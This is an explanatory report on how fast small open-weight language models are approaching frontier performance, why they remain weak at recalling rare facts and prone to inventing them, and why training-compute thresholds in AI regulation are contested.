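By April 2026, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5, Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning on Artificial Analysis's index, and Gemma 4 31B matched it at low reasoning. Gemma 4 31B scored 39, while the previous Gemma model of about that size, from March 2025, scored 10. Both new models fit on one data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. They can also run on a laptop after quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Qwen3.5's 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

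Smaller models have since caught up with these. In Artificial Analysis' November 2026 ranking, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon scored 263, while Gemma 4 31B scored 254. The leading models, with 33 and 27 billion parameters, scored 306 and 303. This suggests that a model small enough for an ordinary laptop is somewhere near GPT-5's level, but it doesn't establish that the two are equal, because the ranking uses a newer index and includes no frontier models.

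Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models of any size trail closed ones. Many of the leading open models are very large, so this comparison is more about access than size. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025. Its May 2026 estimate, which covered the period since January, was four months. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in computer security in October 2026, and of about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble furniture.

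Several researchers have estimated how quickly better methods reduce the resources needed for a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates, including one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) gives a much faster one for parameters, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) adds a figure for total price:

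| Estimate | What shrinks | Time to halve | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Training compute | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running cost, without cheaper hardware and competition | 7.5 months | 3 times |
| Dario Amodei | Compute, through better methods | 6 months | 4 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given test score | 3.6 to 5.2 months | 5 to 10 times |
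| *Densing Law of LLMs* | Parameters | 3.3 months | 12 times |

These figures shouldn't be averaged, because they measure different things. For example, training on more text reduces the number of parameters a model needs without reducing the compute, which may explain part of the gap between the first and last rows.

The Qwen models provide a rough check on the fastest estimate, the "densing law". In Alibaba's own tests, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters performed about as well as the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion. Alibaba released the two families a little over seven months apart, so the number of parameters needed for the same performance fell by about half in that time. The densing law would predict a more than fourfold reduction, but it describes the best model from any developer, so one family could improve more slowly without contradicting it.

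### What small models still do worse

The progress has been very uneven. Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall also penalizes invented answers, and scores can be negative. GPT-5 scored −10 at both medium and low settings, while Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, although both smaller models had matched GPT-5 on the overall index. A larger Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that small models can't close this gap through reasoning alone.

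Bojie Li studied the difference with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many asked when a university, museum or bridge had opened. Others asked for a computer scientist's field and one real piece of that person's work. A model has to store such facts individually. Even if it can narrow a museum's founding to a 500-year span, it still needs about 9 bits to pick the right year, because 2^9 is 512.

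Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the number of parameters explained about 91 percent of the variation in scores. Any advantage newer models had over older ones of the same size was small enough to be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about two percentage points a month. Better training seems to have made small models much better at reasoning without increasing how many facts they can store. The study is a preprint by one author at a company, but results from Artificial Analysis support the same conclusion.

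This makes small models somewhat safer with respect to hazardous knowledge, because they are more likely to have lost the exact quantities in an obscure recipe. But they lose facts because the facts are rare, whether or not they are dangerous. Bojie Li found that recall depended on how often a fact appeared in text. Models often recalled the names of famous places and institutions but not the years they were founded. Swear words, insults and sexual material are very common on the web, so a small model trained on it will probably have learned them thoroughly.

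A small general model is also more likely to give false answers. Models got up to 47 percent of questions about founding years wrong, but under 1 percent of questions about capital cities. Any four-digit number looks plausible as a year. A child who asks when the local museum opened may well get a confident answer that is centuries off.

### Why compute thresholds are contested

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10^26. Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026 show why people question such lines:

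| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scores much higher, yet GPT-4 is above the European threshold and DeepSeek-V3.2 is below it. Grok 4 may have used over 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, but their scores differ by less than the uncertainty in either score.

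If better methods cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of three each year, a model that now takes 10^25 operations to train would take about 10^24 in two years. Training compute can also leave out other computation that contributes to a model's abilities. A student model may need little training compute of its own because its teacher used a lot, and long reasoning increases the compute used to run a model without adding to its training compute.

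Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas capability tests require a finished model and agreement on what to test. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Thresholds are a defensible first way to identify the largest training runs, but a model below the threshold isn't necessarily weak.

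A small model can be trained on broad data. LittleLearner is about 4,000 times below the European threshold and the smallest Qwen3 model is about 80 times below it, so the presumption covers neither. LittleLearner was trained on text filtered to a fifth-grade level, while the Qwen3 model was trained on text in 119 languages and dialects that included science, computer code and trillions of tokens written by other models.
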